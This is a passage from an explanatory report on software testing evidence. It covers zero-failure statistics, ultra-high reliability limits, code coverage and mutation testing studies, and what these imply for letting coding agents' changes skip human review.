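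Audits often find no faults, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true faulty share is *q*, the probability that *n* randomly chosen changes are all clean is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *q* gives a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. After 300 clean audits, a team can be 95 percent confident only that the faulty share is below about 1 percent. If its auditors notice 60 percent of faults, the limit rises to about 1.7 percent. The limit applies only to the mix of work sampled, so a team that has audited 300 changes to the shop has learned little about its accounting scripts.

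The upper limit shows what the evidence rules out, but the review-cost rule needs an expected value. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95 percent limits in decision calculations to be conservative may backfire. Suppose a fault would cost the shop 10,000 euros. With the 1 percent limit, a 50-euro review seems worthwhile because it would prevent 60 euros of harm. A Bayesian who began by treating every faulty share as equally likely would now expect a share of 1 in 302, or 0.33 percent, and the review would prevent only 20 euros of harm. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, halves that estimate. The paper therefore recommends starting from what people already know, which for a coding agent could include its record on similar work and the results of planted faults. A team that wants extra caution can then add an explicit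 safety margin.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For the discount rule, a few hundred audits may be plenty. For the change that could erase customer records, the threshold was one in 2,400. Lowering the 95 percent limit to that level would take about 7,200 clean audits. At 50 euros each, those audits would cost 360,000 euros, more than the loss they are meant to prevent, and a thorough audit would cost more than an ordinary review.

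Aviation has the same problem on a far larger scale. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years. But it is hard to show by testing that a system meets the requirement. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the example of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce one.

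Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that someone who knows nothing else about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Fixing bugs improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found first. In one command and control system they examined, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

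Good engineering practice can't fill the gap by itself. Suppose a development method has met its reliability target on all of the last *n* projects. Assuming no prior knowledge of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance of failure is still 1/12, or about 8 percent. A gate based on a readiness score relies on a similar argument, that a new change can be trusted because codebases with the same practices have done well. This argument may support modest claims if someone has recorded how those codebases did.

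In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier main conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests practical. But as the number of tests grows, more of the remaining doubt concerns whether the simulation is realistic and whether the oracle judges the results correctly.

Having a person review the riskiest changes doesn't provide very high reliability either. A reviewer who catches 60 percent of the remaining faults reduces the number that get through by a factor of 2.5, but the customer-records change needs a tenfold reduction even with the better agent and the stronger checks. A tested backup could do more, because a fault would then mean a few hours spent restoring the data instead of a 200,000-euro loss.

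## Code coverage

Code coverage is popular as a signal partly because it is easy to measure. Groce and colleagues note that many development environments include a tool for it. Coverage also gives a figure when every test passes. Teams need one most then, because the software may be nearly correct or the suite may be too weak to find its faults.

### What coverage measures

Three types of coverage matter for the research on fault detection:

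- **Statement coverage** is the share of a program's executable statements that the tests run.
- **Decision coverage** is the share of branches that the tests take, such as the true and false outcomes of an "if".
- **Modified condition coverage** concerns the separate conditions inside a decision. A decision with *n* conditions needs 2ⁿ tests, one for every combination of true and false. The aviation criterion described earlier is a cheaper relative.

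Suppose the agent writes the shop's discount rule like this:

```python
def order_total(prices, has_voucher):
    total = sum(prices)
    if total > 100 and not has_voucher:
        total = total - 20
    return total
```

The manager wanted the discount on orders of 100 euros or more, so the comparison should be `>=`. As written, a customer whose order comes to exactly 100 euros pays full price. The agent also writes four tests:

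| Order | Gift voucher | Correct total | Program's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 euros | No | 130 | 130 |
| 50 euros | No | 50 | 50 |
| 150 euros | Yes | 150 | 150 |
| 50 euros | Yes | 50 | 50 |

The first test alone runs every statement, including the faulty one. The first two give full decision coverage, and all four give full modified condition coverage. All four tests pass despite the fault because none uses an order of exactly 100 euros. A test can expose a fault only if it runs the faulty code with an input that makes the result wrong and compares that result with the right one.

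### 31,000 random test suites

Coverage could still be a useful signal if suites that run more code usually catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, tested this on five open-source Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. Each program came with its developers' tests, from 628 for the database HSQLDB to 7,947 for the Closure compiler. The researchers drew 1,000 random suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 and more tests) from each program's tests, or 31,000 suites in total.

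The study used mutants as its faults. A mutant is a version of the program that a tool has edited, for example by changing a constant or removing a call to another part of the program. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can detect them, and researchers try to leave these "equivalent" mutants out of the count.

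The study scored each suite in two ways:

raw effectiveness = mutants detected / all non-equivalent mutants

normalized effectiveness = mutants detected / non-equivalent mutants in the lines that the suite runs

Suppose a program's mutants are spread evenly through its code. Suite A runs 50 percent of the code and detects 80 percent of the mutants there, while suite B runs 60 percent and detects 70 percent. Suite B has the higher raw score (42 percent against 40) because it runs more code, but suite A has the higher normalized score (80 percent against 70) because it checks the code it runs more thoroughly. If a team already knows that its tests run the lines an agent has changed, the normalized score is more useful.

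The researchers compared coverage and effectiveness on Kendall's scale, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical ones). When they ignored the number of tests in each suite, the correlations with statement coverage were mostly high:

| Program | Correlation with raw effectiveness | Correlation with normalized effectiveness | Mutants assumed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 | 35% |
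| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 | 11% |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 | 0.4% |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 | 11% |

HSQLDB's higher-coverage test suites detected more mutants in total but a smaller share of the mutants they reached. Some of its tests evidently run a lot of code but check little of it.

Larger suites tend to run more code and detect more mutants, so the researchers next compared only suites with the same number of tests. The correlation between coverage and effectiveness fell in every program. For Joda Time, it dropped from 0.80–0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, the correlation with raw effectiveness dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size. In general, coverage still correlated moderately with raw effectiveness but weakly with normalized effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage may indicate an inadequate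 suite, but that high coverage does not indicate an effective one.

Stricter types of coverage added little information. The suites ranked in nearly the same order under all three types, with correlations of 0.91 or 0.92 between types, so a suite with high statement coverage usually had high decision coverage too. A gate that switched from statement coverage to a stricter type would therefore take more work to satisfy and might not separate good suites from bad ones any better.

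The study's main weakness is its treatment of equivalent mutants. Nobody could inspect almost 148,000 mutants by hand, so the researchers assumed that any mutant the developers' full suite missed was equivalent to the original program. For Apache POI, this removed 35 percent of the mutants. The full suite never runs a third of that program's statements, so some of the discarded mutants may have been real faults in untested code. This would matter little if the discarded mutants were a random sample, but they may not be. If developers often test for off-by-one errors, for example, mutants of that kind are more likely to stay in the count.

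The assumption also gives every full suite a perfect score. The results measure how close a small suite comes to the developers' full suite, but not how many faults the full suite misses. A team needs that second figure to decide whether to skip review.

The random suites also rarely reached very high coverage, and several earlier studies of much smaller programs had found that effectiveness rose mainly at high coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply that a relationship that appears only above 90 percent would be useless to most developers, who seldom reach that level. It could still be useful for a gate with a threshold above 90 percent, especially now that agents can write tests easily.

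### Comparing whole projects

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, compared whole projects, as a gate has to. They started with 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. Many of those did not build, failed their own tests or took more than an hour to analyse. The researchers obtained both statement coverage and the number of mutants detected for 232 projects.

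Statement coverage predicted the share of mutants detected better than any other type. Its Kendall correlation was 0.82, against 0.77 for branch coverage and 0.67 for path coverage, which counts the different routes through a piece of code. Once the researchers knew a project's statement coverage, its size and complexity did not improve the prediction. The line that fitted the data best was:

share of mutants detected = 0.87 × statement coverage

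According to this formula, tests with 80 percent coverage detect about 70 percent of mutants, and tests with full coverage detect 87 percent. The estimated miss rates are therefore about 30 percent and 13 percent.

The fit has an R² of 0.94, where 1 would mean that coverage explained all the variation, but this R² uses an easier baseline than usual. R² ordinarily measures how much better a formula predicts than guessing the average. The researchers forced the line through zero, reasonably, because tests that run nothing detect nothing. R² then measures the improvement over guessing that every suite detects no mutants.

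The prediction was also weaker in the range where a gate would use it. The correlation was 0.82 across all the projects but 0.46 among the 41 with at least 80 percent statement coverage. Leaving ties aside, the project with higher coverage detected a larger share of mutants in about 73 percent of pairs in that group, compared with 91 percent across all the projects. Coverage is therefore better at separating well-tested projects from badly tested ones than at ranking the well-tested ones. The projects were also small, with a median of 686 lines, so the formula may not hold for a codebase like the shop's.

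Statement coverage may also predict mutants better than it predicts real faults. The tool creates mutants throughout a program, and a project's number of mutants closely tracked its number of statements. A suite that runs more statements therefore tends to reach more mutants. Branch coverage lacks this advantage because it counts a one-line branch the same as a fifty-line one. Groce and colleagues note that nobody knows whether real faults are spread as evenly, and warn that the link between coverage and real faults might be too weak to rely on.

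Gopinath and colleagues repeated the analysis with suites from Randoop, a tool that generates tests partly at random. The correlation for statement coverage was 0.54, compared with 0.82 for the suites that came with the projects. So the same coverage figure can be less informative when a machine wrote the tests. Coding agents write tests very differently from Randoop, so this result doesn't show how informative coverage is for their tests.

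### Whether to hold the number of tests fixed

Gopinath and Holmes, who had worked on the two opposing studies, later joined Chen and colleagues in arguing that researchers should not hold the number of tests fixed. One reason is that developers don't work to a set number of tests. They write a test to try out a new feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, and the number of tests is a by-product. The number is also a poor measure of how much a suite tests, because developers can put twenty checks into one test or spread them over twenty.

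Another reason is statistical. If coverage rises almost perfectly with the number of tests, suites with the same number of tests will have nearly the same coverage. With so little variation in coverage, the correlation can be low even if coverage matters a great deal.

A lower correlation also doesn't show that coverage was irrelevant. A developer who wants to reach an untested function may write five more tests, and those tests may catch a fault. In that case, pursuing coverage helped find the fault by adding tests, so a comparison that holds the number of tests fixed removes the effect it was meant to measure. But the data would look much the same if only the number of tests mattered and coverage merely rose with it, so a correlation isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

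Chen and colleagues therefore ran a different experiment with 231 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of past bugs in open-source Java programs. For each fault, they built suites by picking from the developers' tests at random and keeping only those that raised coverage. They compared each suite with a random selection of the same number of tests and repeated this 100 times per fault. The suites chosen for coverage were more likely to catch the fault. They also did at least as well as suites chosen to detect mutants, until coverage could rise no further. After that, adding tests that detected more mutants worked best.

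This is good evidence that coverage helps developers decide which test to add next, but it does not show that a suite with high coverage is strong enough. In another part of the experiment, the researchers took suites that caught a fault and removed tests while still meeting the same coverage goal. The reduced suites were substantially less likely to catch the fault. A team that deleted apparently redundant tests to speed up its builds could therefore keep its coverage at 90 percent but miss more faults.

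A gate can use coverage to predict a low miss rate even if coverage doesn't itself cause tests to catch faults, as long as teams with high coverage also tend to write careful checks. The prediction becomes unreliable when an agent raises coverage without writing careful checks, which it can do in minutes.

### Bugs found after release

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, compared coverage with the bugs that users report in 100 open-source Java projects, each with at least 5,000 lines. For each project, they chose a release at least six months old, ran its tests to measure coverage, and counted the bugs recorded against that release.

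Projects with higher coverage did not have noticeably fewer bugs. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.059, too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation with bugs per line was slightly positive (0.157) but also not statistically significant. Among individual files, the correlation was −0.023. This was statistically significant because there were so many files, but it is too small to be useful.

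When the researchers divided each project's coverage by its complexity, projects with higher values tended to have fewer bugs (a correlation of −0.359). This could simply reflect size, because large projects tend to be more complex and to have more bugs. The relationship disappeared when the researchers also divided the number of bugs by the number of lines of code.

Kochhar and colleagues report that Mockus and colleagues had earlier found mixed results in two commercial products. Higher coverage was weakly correlated with fewer later defects in a call-centre system from Avaya, but it was correlated with more defects in Microsoft's Windows Vista.

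In *Does Unit-Tested Code Crash?*, Chioteli, Batas and Spinellis (2019) studied 126,026 crash reports from one release of Eclipse, a program for writing code. Each report lists the methods (named blocks of code) that were active when the program failed, starting with the one where the error occurred. The researchers counted a method as tested only if its class, the unit of code it belongs to, had its own test file and the tests ran more than 98.3 percent of the method's lines. Of the 589 tested methods, 67 (11.4 percent) appeared at the top of a crash report, compared with 1,099 of the other 8,934 (12.3 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

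The comparison may understate the benefit of testing because it includes only methods that appeared among the first ten in at least one crash report. If good tests kept a method out of crash reports, the method would not be in the data.

The researchers also examined why tested methods had crashed. Some methods were not faulty and had only reported a problem elsewhere. Others were faulty, but the tests had run them only while preparing to test something else, or had left out the input that caused the crash. One method worked with every value the tests supplied but failed when it received no value. Tests often covered methods incidentally. They ran 6,042 of the 9,523 methods in the study, but 4,890 of those 6,042 belonged to classes for which the researchers found no test file.

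Neither study shows that tests fail to catch faults. The number of bugs left after release depends on how many faults developers introduce and what share of them the tests miss. Developers may write the most tests for code they expect to go wrong, so code with high coverage could have both more faults to begin with and tests that miss a smaller share of them. Tests may also have caught many faults before release. Popular projects may receive more bug reports because they have more users.

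The results are evidence against using coverage alone to decide where an agent may work without review, because code with high coverage had about as many remaining bugs as other code. They are less informative about very high coverage across a whole project, since only eight of the 100 projects that Kochhar and colleagues studied had coverage above 75 percent.

### Coverage of the lines an agent changes

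Project-wide coverage barely falls when an agent adds a little untested code. Suppose the shop's codebase has 100,000 executable lines and its tests run 90,000 of them. If the agent adds 50 lines that no test runs, coverage falls from 90 percent to 89.96 percent, and the change would still pass a gate that requires 85 percent. Changed-line coverage, which is the percentage of added or altered lines that tests run, would be zero.

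*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests from five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. The researchers measured coverage for 213 of the Java requests and 1,664 of the Python requests. All of these had been merged, and came from projects that had at least ten requests by agents and that the researchers could build and test. If the agent had changed any tests, they ran the suite with and without those changes to separate the agent's tests from the existing ones.

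The existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java and 27.0 percent in Python:

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines that existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| Coverage of the median pull request | 71.1% | 0% |
| Pull requests with no changed line run by existing tests | Not reported | 64.8% |

For almost two-thirds of the Python requests, passing the existing tests could show only that the change had not broken something else. Python usually runs a file's import statements, which bring in other code, when it loads the file. But 58 percent of the import lines that agents added never ran, so in many cases the tests probably never loaded the file.

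The Java and Python figures are not directly comparable because the Java figures come from only ten projects, which were much smaller than the typical Java project in the full collection. The 34 Python projects were closer to typical. The low Python figure also reflects the projects as much as the agents, since a better agent would not by itself make the existing tests reach more code.

A capable agent could fill the gap by writing its own tests. Of the 4,387 pull requests that changed the program, 49.6 percent also changed tests. Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests*, found that the share of agents' pull requests that added or modified a test file rose from 31 percent in January 2025 to 52 percent in July. Much of the increase came from OpenAI's Codex, which opened more than two-thirds of the pull requests in July. For Devin, another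 agent, the share of pull requests with test changes stayed at about a third for most of the period.

However, the presence of tests is a poor substitute for coverage. Dipongkor and colleagues found that where agents had changed both program and tests, the test changes raised average coverage of the changed lines from 70.5 to 86.1 percent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 percent in Python. A gate that checked only whether a request included tests would have treated all 669 requests alike, although coverage rose in only 23 of the 64 Java requests and 136 of the 605 Python ones.

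The agents' tests helped most with new features. They raised coverage from 39.7 to 87.0 percent in 17 such Java requests, and from 18.3 to 31.3 percent in Python.

The reasons coverage did not improve differed by language. In many of the Java requests, existing tests already ran every changed line, so coverage could not rise. In the other Java requests without improvement, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. This group was small, so a few large deletions could explain the numbers, and an agent may have good reason to delete a test for a feature it has removed. But a reviewer would want to see such deletions, and changed-line coverage does not show them. In Python, about three-quarters of the requests without improvement added new tests, but these tests did not run the code the agent had changed.

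Error handling had some of the worst coverage in both languages. Tests failed to run 86.0 percent of the lines added in Java's try-catch blocks, which attempt an operation and handle any failure, though that figure comes from only 43 lines. They missed 81.0 percent of the 1,356 lines added in the Python equivalents. Tests missed only 16.1 percent of the Java lines that simply assign a value. In the shop, error-handling code might decide what happens when the payment provider stops responding halfway through an order. A mistake there could charge a customer twice, and the team might not find out until the provider next fails.

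Changed-line coverage also misses some problems. Dipongkor and colleagues calculated it from added lines, as such tools commonly do, so a change that only deletes code has no score. For example, if the condition that excludes gift vouchers were on a separate line and the agent deleted it, there would be no added line to cover. The measure also can't detect code that the agent should have written but didn't, or damage elsewhere in the program. If the agent changes a function to return cents, tests may run every changed line even though the invoices are now wrong because the invoice code still treats the result as euros.

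The researchers also did not check how many of the changes were faulty, so their results show how often tests ran an agent's code but not how often the tests caught its mistakes.

### What a gate can infer from coverage

Coverage limits what tests can catch, because tests will almost certainly miss a fault in a line they don't run. If an agent's faults are spread evenly over the lines it changes, existing tests with the coverage that Dipongkor and colleagues measured could catch at most 27.0 percent of the faults in Python and 61.5 percent in Java. The rest would go undetected unless other checks caught them.

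These limits can be used in the earlier rule for skipping review. With a fault rate of 10 percent and no false alarms, at least 7.5 percent of the passing Python changes would be faulty, and at least 4.1 percent of the Java ones. In the example where a review costs 50 euros and an average fault costs 2,000, review was worthwhile above about 4.2 percent, so the Python changes need review. The Java changes fall just below the threshold, but only if the tests catch every fault in every line they run. If they catch 80 percent of those faults, the faulty share rises to 5.3 percent and review is worthwhile.

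Low coverage can therefore justify withholding autonomy even without other evidence about the tests. A coverage limit matters most when a team applies it to the lines in a particular change. A gate could send a change to a person whenever tests don't run every line it adds, and show the reviewer which lines were missed. The gate should not exempt error handling just because it is hard to test.

High coverage gives no comparable guarantee that tests will catch faults, but the formula from Gopinath and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how many they miss. At 80 percent coverage, the estimated miss rate is about 30 percent, so with the same fault rate, 3.3 percent of passing changes would be faulty. That would be low enough to skip review if a fault costs 2,000 euros. If a fault costs 10,000 euros, the threshold falls to 0.83 percent, and even full coverage would be insufficient because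 an estimated 1.4 percent of passing changes would still be faulty.

Those estimates come from mutants in small projects, so a team that wants to stop reviewing the agent's code also needs to know how often its own tests fail when they run a faulty line.

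## Mutation score

A team can estimate that figure with mutation testing. A tool makes mutants of the team's own program and runs the tests on each one. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests detect.

### Scoring the shop's tests

Suppose the team has corrected the discount rule to include orders of exactly 100 euros:

```python
def order_total(prices, has_voucher):
    total = sum(prices)
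    if total >= 100 and not has_voucher:
        total = total - 20
    return total
```

The agent's four tests still use orders of 150 and 50 euros, each with and without a gift voucher. A mutation tool makes one edit to the function at a time. Each edited version is a mutant, and it survives if every test passes. The table compares two test suites on six mutants. One suite checks that each total is exactly right, while the other places the same four orders but checks only that the total is above zero.

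| Edit | Tests that check the exact total | Tests that check for a total above zero |
|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | Survives | Survives |
| `>=` becomes `<` | Detected | Survives |
| `and` becomes `or` | Detected | Survives |
| `not has_voucher` becomes `has_voucher` | Detected | Survives |
| `- 20` becomes `+ 20` | Detected | Survives |
| The discount line disappears | Detected | Survives |
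| Mutation score | 5 of 6 (83%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

Both suites have full coverage. The only mutant that survives the stricter suite contains the agent's original mistake. A fifth test, with an order of exactly 100 euros, would detect it and raise the score to 100 percent.

*Lecture 2*, from a university course, gives an example of an equivalent mutant, which no test can detect. The original function returns *a* if *a* < *b* and otherwise returns *b*. Changing `<` to `<=` affects only the case where the two numbers are equal, and both versions then return the same value. The mutation score excludes equivalent mutants, so if the tests detect 80 of 100 mutants and 10 of the 20 undetected ones are equivalent, the score is 80 out of 90, or 89 percent. No algorithm can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the undetected mutants or accept an approximate score.

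### Whether mutants resemble real faults

A gate can rely on the mutation score only if tests that catch mutants also catch real faults. Andrews, Briand and colleagues (2006) examined this in *Using Mutation Analysis for Assessing and Comparing Testing Coverage Criteria*, using 34 real faults and 736 mutants of a European Space Agency program of about 6,000 lines. They built 230 test suites for each of four types of coverage and compared the share of mutants each suite detected with the share of real faults it caught.

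On average, the mutation score and the share of real faults caught differed by only about one percentage point. For individual suites, the typical error was 8 to 10 percent of the true value, so a suite that caught 80 percent of the real faults might have a mutation score of 73 or 87 percent. A gate needs this kind of result because a team could then read the score as an approximate catch rate, but this result comes from one small program.

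*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examines 357 past faults in five open-source Java programs. When developers fix a fault, they often add a test that would have exposed it. The researchers compared 480 pairs of test suites, one with such a test and one without. The suite with the test detected more mutants in 75 percent of the pairs, but covered more statements in only 46 percent. They found that 73 percent of the faults were "coupled" to a mutant, meaning that a test that exposed the fault also detected a mutant that the other tests had missed.

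The mutation score rose in 59 percent of the pairs where coverage did not, but only slightly. The new test detected two more mutants on average, out of what could be hundreds. A suite that misses a serious fault can therefore score nearly the same as one that catches it.

The researchers also generated more than 35,000 test suites with older, non-AI tools. For 182 of 194 faults, the suites that caught the fault had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both suites ran. The mutation score also predicted fault detection better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs.

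Papadakis, Shin and colleagues suspected that this link was mostly due to the number of tests in a suite. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), they drew thousands of random test suites for each of 231 of the same Java faults and 68 faults from C programs. When the suites varied in size, most correlations between mutation score and fault detection were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among suites of the same size, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

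However, the suites with the highest scores were still noticeably better at catching faults. Where the difference was statistically significant, the top tenth were more likely to catch a fault than other suites of the same size, by an average of 11 percentage points for the Java faults and 46 for the C faults. The difference was not significant for 40 percent of the Java faults and 13 percent of the C faults.

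The two studies differ more in how they interpret the data than in the data itself. When Papadakis and colleagues ignored the number of tests, their correlations were consistent with the earlier study's. Just and colleagues had not held that number fixed, and Chen and colleagues later argued that nobody should, for the same reasons they gave about coverage. A gate has to assess whatever test suite a project has, so it can use a correlation that comes partly from the number of tests.

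The number of tests predicted fault detection about as well as the mutation score did, which raises the question of whether mutation testing is worth the resources it takes. But that comparison was between suites for the same program. Five hundred tests might be enough for one codebase and far too few for another, and an agent could easily add hundreds that check nothing. The mutation score at least measures whether the tests detect changes in the code.

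Papadakis and colleagues also found why the score is a crude measure. For half of the faults, at least one mutant failed almost the same tests as the fault did, but only about 1 percent of all mutants resembled the fault even moderately. The rest mostly added noise to the score, so knowing which mutants survived can be more useful than knowing the percentage.

### Bugs that developers fixed later

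Ahmed, Gopinath and colleagues (2016), in *Can Testedness be Effectively Measured?*, asked whether well-tested code needs fewer bug fixes later. They measured the coverage and mutation score of each statement, block, method and class in 49 open-source Java projects as of 1 December 2014. They then counted the bug fixes to each piece of code until someone changed it for another reason.

Higher mutation scores went with fewer later bug fixes, as expected, but the correlation was weak, between about −0.10 and −0.19, and coverage did no better. Simple thresholds were more informative. Statements with a mutation score of at least 75 percent averaged 0.58 later bug fixes, compared with 1.16 for the others.

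Much of that difference came from coverage, since a statement that no test runs has a mutation score of zero. Among statements that tests did run, those above the threshold averaged 0.58 bug fixes and those below it averaged 0.95. Mutation testing added useful information, but high-scoring code still had more than half as many bug fixes as other covered code. A threshold of 75 percent was no better than several others, so the study does not identify a safe level for a gate.

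These differences may not be due to the tests alone, because careful developers may write both better code and better tests. The researchers also used software to identify bug fixes, and it found only 43 percent of them. They argue that this should not bias the comparison, since the software did not take testing into account.

### Faults that mutants represent badly

Of the 357 faults that Just and colleagues studied, 95 (27 percent) were not coupled to any mutant. The researchers examined each one and concluded that better mutation tools could have represented 32 of them. For example, a tool could swap two arguments of the same type or delete a "return" statement, which most tools avoid because the result may not compile. For the other 63 faults (about 17 percent of the total), they found no suitable edit. In 37 of these, the developers had to change or rewrite a wrong algorithm. Seven more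 came from code that should not have been there.

Google's engineers found a similar pattern when they studied 1,502 high-priority bugs (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021, *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*). For 30 percent of the bugs, no mutant would have pointed to the gap in the tests. The researchers inspected 50 of these and could not think of a suitable kind of mutant for 23, which included subtle configuration mistakes and errors in higher-level specifications. If that sample is typical, about 14 percent of all the bugs were beyond the reach of mutation testing.

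For example, if the agent misreads the shop's "20 off" discount as 20 percent and writes its tests to match, the suite could detect every mutant of that function and score 100 percent while the discount is still wrong. A mutant also can't easily represent a missing feature. If the agent forgets to exclude gift vouchers, the code has no voucher condition for the tool to edit.

Suppose 10 percent of the agent's changes are faulty, and tests with a perfect mutation score catch every coupled fault but none of the 27 percent that are not coupled. Then, by a rough calculation, 2.9 percent of the passing changes would be faulty. The earlier estimate for full coverage was lower, at 1.4 percent, because it was based only on mutants and left out the faults they cannot represent. In the earlier example, 2.9 percent would be low enough to skip a 50-euro review if a fault costs 2,000 euros, but not if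 it costs 10,000.

The true figure could be lower, because tests often catch faults that no mutant resembles. It could also be higher, because a test can detect a mutant without exposing the fault coupled to it, and agents may misunderstand requirements more often than the developers in these studies did.

### Mutating only the changed lines

Mutation testing takes a lot of computer time because the tests have to run again for each mutant. If the shop's suite takes five minutes, testing one mutant for each of its 100,000 executable lines would take nearly a year. At one mutant per executable line, a 50-line change needs at most 50 mutants. If the tests that run those lines take ten seconds, testing all 50 mutants takes about eight minutes.

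*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google uses mutation testing in code review. Google's codebase has about two billion lines, so computing a mutation score for all of it is impractical. When a developer submits a change for review, the system mutates only the added or altered lines that tests execute. It makes at most one mutant per line and shows some of the surviving mutants to the author and reviewers. A reviewer can mark a mutant "Please fix", which asks the author for a better test, or "Not useful".

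Many survivors are not worth fixing. For instance, a mutant might reserve space for 16 items in a list instead of 64, although the list grows as needed. A test could detect this, but it would then fail whenever someone made a harmless adjustment. At first, Google's developers considered 85 percent of the reported mutants unproductive in this way. Engineers wrote more than a hundred rules to skip code such as logging statements, and by the end developers rated 89 percent of mutants as productive. But developers rated only about 3 percent of the reported mutants, so that figure may not hold for the rest.

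In a sample of 5,000 changes, the usual method produced a median of 820 mutants per change. Limiting mutants to one per line reduced the median to 77, and skipping uninteresting code reduced it to 7. With so few mutants, a percentage is a poor basis for a gate, since one survivor lowers the score from 100 to 86 percent. A gate could instead require that no important mutant survives. But even with Google's filters, the median change had two survivors, so a gate that allowed none would initially stop at least half of changes.

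The kinds of edit a tool makes also affect the result. Google uses five: replacing arithmetic operators, replacing comparisons, replacing logical connectors, inserting an operator such as "not", and deleting statements. Just and colleagues found that changes to conditions and comparisons, along with deleted statements, were most often coupled to real faults. Adding more kinds of edit would represent more faults but could give reviewers too many useless mutants. For example, replacing one variable name with another can quadruple the number of mutants.

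Andrews and colleagues suggest choosing mutants that are about as hard to detect as the remaining faults. This could matter for coding agents, which usually run the tests and fix the obvious failures before submitting a change. The faults that remain will be harder to catch than an average mutant, so an ordinary mutation score would overstate how many of them the tests catch. A team could correct for this by counting only mutants that very few tests detect.

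The best evidence for mutating each change comes from Petrović and colleagues' study of 1,502 bugs at Google. They generated mutants in the faulty code, in the lines that developers later changed to fix each bug. For 70 percent of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the tests that existed at the time but was caught by the tests added with the fix. The existing tests ran the faulty code, so a coverage report would not have revealed the problem. A surviving mutant would have given the developer a reason to write a better test, which might have exposed the bug.

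A gate based on mutants would not necessarily stop 70 percent of bugs, because the developer would still have to write a test that exposed both the mutant and the fault. The researchers also left out 222 bugs in code where faults can do the most harm, because so many other programs depended on that code that testing the mutants would have taken too long.

Mutating changed lines also has the same blind spots as changed-line coverage, such as deleted code and damage elsewhere in the program.

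### Tests written to catch mutants

Developers at Google improved their tests in response to mutants. Petrović and colleagues report that the median number of surviving mutants shown fell from one at the start of a review to zero when the change was merged. Files that had gone through this process more often also had fewer surviving mutants in later changes. Projects chose whether to take part, so some of the improvement may be due to which teams joined. However, the number of tests did not grow in the same way in projects that saw only coverage reports.

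A coding agent could do the same work much faster, and a case in *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* shows why it might need to. An agent had written all the tests for an analytics dashboard with little supervision. One file had 100 percent statement coverage and 75 percent branch coverage, but 13 of its mutants survived. The file had no unit tests. A large acceptance test, which exercised much of the application, had run the file's code without checking all the results. This is only one file, but agents can easily produce the same pattern elsewhere because broad tests raise coverage quickly.

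*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and Robert, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to create mutants for a particular concern, such as privacy, and then writes tests to catch the ones that existing tests miss. Meta applied it to 10,795 classes in its Android apps, which produced 9,095 mutants and 571 new tests. Messenger and WhatsApp engineers accepted 73 percent of the tests they were shown and judged 36 percent relevant to privacy. The shop could use the same approach to create mutants that charge a customer twice, instead of relying on random changes to operators.

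The system also uses a language model to identify equivalent mutants. When the model labelled a mutant equivalent, it was right 79 percent of the time, and it found 47 percent of the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing raised these figures to 95 and 96 percent. A gate that runs without a reviewer would need a similar check. Missing an equivalent mutant would send a sound change to a person unnecessarily, while wrongly labelling a mutant equivalent would hide a real gap in the tests.

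Tests written to detect mutants are not always much better at catching real faults. Just and colleagues ran a test generator called EvoSuite with two different goals. When the goal was branch coverage, suites averaged 21 tests, and 21.1 percent of the suites caught the real fault. When the goal was detecting mutants, suites averaged 171 tests, and 24.1 percent of the suites caught the fault. Language models may do better, but engineers' acceptance of Meta's tests does not measure whether they do.

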